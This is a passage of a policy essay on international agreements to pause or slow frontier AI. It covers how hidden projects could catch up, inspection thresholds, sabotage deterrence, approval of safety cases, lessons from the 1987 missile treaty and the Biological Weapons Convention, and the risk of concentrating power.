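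*h* × log₂(1/*s*).

Reaching a tenth takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months at the eight-month halving time mentioned earlier, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives 17 months to almost four years. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. At that rate the project would need 15 months.

| Secret project's share of the leader's compute | Needs halve every 8 months | Needs fall sixfold a year | Needs halve every 16 months |
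|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 months | 9 months | 32 months |
| 10% | 27 months | 15 months | 53 months |
| 1% | 53 months | 31 months | 106 months |

The last column shows what would happen if a pause halved the 2024 rate of progress. Some slowing is likely, because the big companies would no longer be discovering and publishing new methods. A secret project could not recruit openly, and it would have no new models to copy and few chips for experiments. AI systems might speed up its research, but they would have to run on the same hidden chips.

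As methods improve, inspectors would need to find smaller projects. If the number of chips a project needs halves every eight months, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 10,000 chips would have to look for clusters of about 160 after four years. If the number falls sixfold each year, they would have to look for clusters of about eight.

Carlsmith therefore thinks limits on compute could work for at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, but he doubts they could last for decades. Choussat and Khoja think joint inspections could be enough for "many years of delay", which seems optimistic unless a pause slows research a lot. The first few years would probably be the most useful for alignment research anyway.

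### What happens after someone cheats

Governments would have some time to deal with a secret project. If inspectors found the 10% project after nine months and the other country took three months to decide what to do, the project would still be 3 to 15 months from catching up.

A country would have much less time to respond if its rival broke the agreement openly. The rival's government could expel the inspectors and order its largest data centres to resume training the same day, without having fallen behind during the pause. The first country could resume too, and fear of restarting the race might discourage cheating. But that threat would do little to deter a country already close to building a dangerous system, so some proposals include stronger threats.

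Scher and others drafted a treaty in 2025 that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. Owners would have to house any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s where inspectors could monitor its use. The treaty would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer, and it would let members act against a project that threatened to build it.

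The 16-chip threshold is strict enough to stay useful for years as methods improve, but it would also mean monitoring many universities and small businesses that pose no danger. Carlsmith notes that the treaty aims only to stop progress, and he thinks plans with no serious way to approve further development are less likely to win support. Scher and others accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

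In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on threats. They argue that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with secret cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Each country would then have a reason to hold back even without a signed agreement. Choussat and Khoja would keep sabotage as a fallback in case a country refused inspections.

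The threat of attack may not be believable when it would be most useful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over work that seems harmless. They think a country might take the risk if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. So the threat might do little to stop a project early on and then lead to war later.

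Carlsmith considers deterrence by sabotage dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if a country learns to defend its data centres. Sabotage might also slow a project without stopping it. If one attack every six months set the project back two months, it would still advance at two-thirds of its normal speed.

A treaty could use the same threat. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them. A government that expelled the inspectors would then risk losing the machines it wanted to use. But military planners would have to agree to leave some of their country's most valuable assets open to attack.

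### Who approves the next step

A good agreement would also let development continue once it was safe enough. Within one country, a company could give a regulator a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough for the next step. The regulator would keep the company's secrets from its competitors, much as aviation authorities judge aircraft designs without passing them on to other manufacturers.

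Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rivals. Suppose Northlab asks an international body to approve its next model. The body's experts need to know how Northlab will train it, and some of them are Chinese or might be working secretly for China. If Northlab's method halves the compute needed and someone leaks it, a state cheating on the agreement through a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute can catch up in about 19 months instead of 27.

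There are several possible ways around this:

- **Neutral examiners.** The body could employ only experts from other countries. Burnham has offered the help of Britain's AI Security Institute to other governments, but China might not trust examiners from an American ally.
- **AI examiners.** An AI system could read the safety case and report only whether it was good enough. Both countries would have to trust the examiner, which is the very thing they would be unsure of with the systems under review.
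- **No approvals.** Everyone could simply stop. This would protect secrets, but people could never use the results of the safety work to move forward.
- **Openness.** The companies could share their methods with everyone. The leader would then give up much of its advantage.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan for the United States, China and other major powers to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly, perhaps for a decade or so. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, says the companies should reveal "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

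This would largely solve the approval problem, because there would be few secrets left to protect, but it would also give the same information to secret projects. If methods kept improving at the eight-month rate until 2040, training a model as good as today's best would take about a millionth of the compute it takes now. The plan would therefore need to slow research as well as training.

One advantage of a slowdown over a complete stop is that cheats would take longer to catch up with the legal projects. A secret project that started with a tenth of the legal projects' effective compute and doubled it every eight months would catch up in 27 months if the legal projects stood still. If they could double theirs every year, it would need more than six and a half years.

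Kokotajlo accepts that governments will probably not listen, but thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good. The United States would have to give up the most under the plan, since American companies have more secrets. But a government that had already accepted whole-lab inspections would have given up most of this secrecy, so Carlsmith's problem would add much less to the sacrifice.

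### The missile treaty of 1987

Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into secret military sites. The treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991.

Each side first declared how many missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors then visited to check the numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years each side could also inspect declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Once inspectors had named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

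Inspectors also lived near one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a legal long-range missile, part of which resembled a banned one. American inspectors therefore checked what left the gates and X-rayed large containers. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would face a similar problem, because a data centre can use the same chips for a permitted job or a forbidden one.

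Secrecy was nearly an obstacle even here. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere, but they backed away from this demand in 1987, when Moscow seemed ready to agree. The United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its sensitive sites.

The treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept inspections when both want the agreement. But missiles are much easier to inspect than AI. An inspector can count missiles, and a single banned one is proof of cheating, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Inspectors can also measure a missile without learning how to build one, while AI inspectors would probably have to study the methods that make a company's models valuable. The missile limits also never needed to change, but limits on compute would have to tighten as methods improved.

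The treaty also shows that finding a violation does not necessarily stop it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. After five years of argument, the United States withdrew and the treaty collapsed. A five-year delay would be far too long for AI if a secret project could catch up in 15 to 27 months.

### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows that a country can break a treaty that has no inspections. The convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but the Soviet Union, which had helped to create it, secretly expanded its own programme.

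Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the military site but could not prove it.

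The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Some of the scientists had believed that the United States was cheating too, so the lack of inspections may also have made it easier for them to justify their work.

Countries later tried to add inspections. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of its drug companies and defence research. It also objected that the inspections might not catch cheats. AI companies and their governments would probably make both arguments against inspecting whole labs.

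In some ways, AI should be easier to police than biological weapons. A dangerous germ can be grown in ordinary laboratory equipment, while building a frontier model currently takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed mostly hidden for about 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect. A secret AI project might need only two years, so an AI agreement could not rely on someone eventually revealing a violation.

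An agreement could encourage people to report secret AI projects sooner by offering whistleblowers money and a safe place to live. Such projects would need skilled researchers, and some of them might be as worried about the dangers of AI as the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Rewarding whistleblowers would be cheap compared with almost any other way of finding hidden projects.

### Who would hold the power

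One of Carlsmith's main concerns about restraint is that an agreement strong enough to stop the United States or China from building superintelligence would give somebody a lot of power. He worries less about national regulators, because an agency can approve or refuse a new aircraft without owning any aircraft. Regulating a technology and owning it would be harder to keep separate internationally, since there is no neutral authority that the great powers would trust to judge them.

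Two alternatives seem especially risky to him. Countries could merge their AI work into a single project, which might control the world's only superintelligence. Or one country could become powerful enough to force the rest to obey. Either would make a race less likely, but people would have few ways to resist whoever was in charge. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

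In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working. China might object in the same way to an AI plan that let American companies keep their lead while inspectors went through Chinese laboratories.

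Racing could concentrate power too, because the first company or government to build superintelligence might not have to answer to anyone. An agreement could give people more time to prevent that, so someone who fears concentrated power should compare it with the race, not with the world as it is now.

Carlsmith mentions several safeguards. Governments could divide oversight among independent bodies, so that the people who inspected laboratories did not also decide punishments, and require these bodies to publish what they do. They could also include sunset clauses, which would end the agreement's powers on a set date unless members renewed them. The AI Futures plan would spread power in another way, by keeping several companies in several countries near the frontier.

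Some of these safeguards would weaken the agreement. A country that wanted to race could wait for the sunset date and refuse to renew. Independent bodies might take longer to agree on a response, and more companies at the frontier would mean more places to inspect. These weaknesses are a good reason to write the emergency procedures in advance, but not to give one body all the power.

The danger also grows with the length of the pause. In the first year, inspectors might only need to watch chip factories and large data centres, which would affect few people. After several years, once methods had improved, they might have to search offices for a few dozen chips or monitor what individual researchers were working on. A pause of two or three years could be compatible with a fairly free society, while one lasting decades might require the kind of surveillance that many supporters of an American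 lead are trying to prevent.
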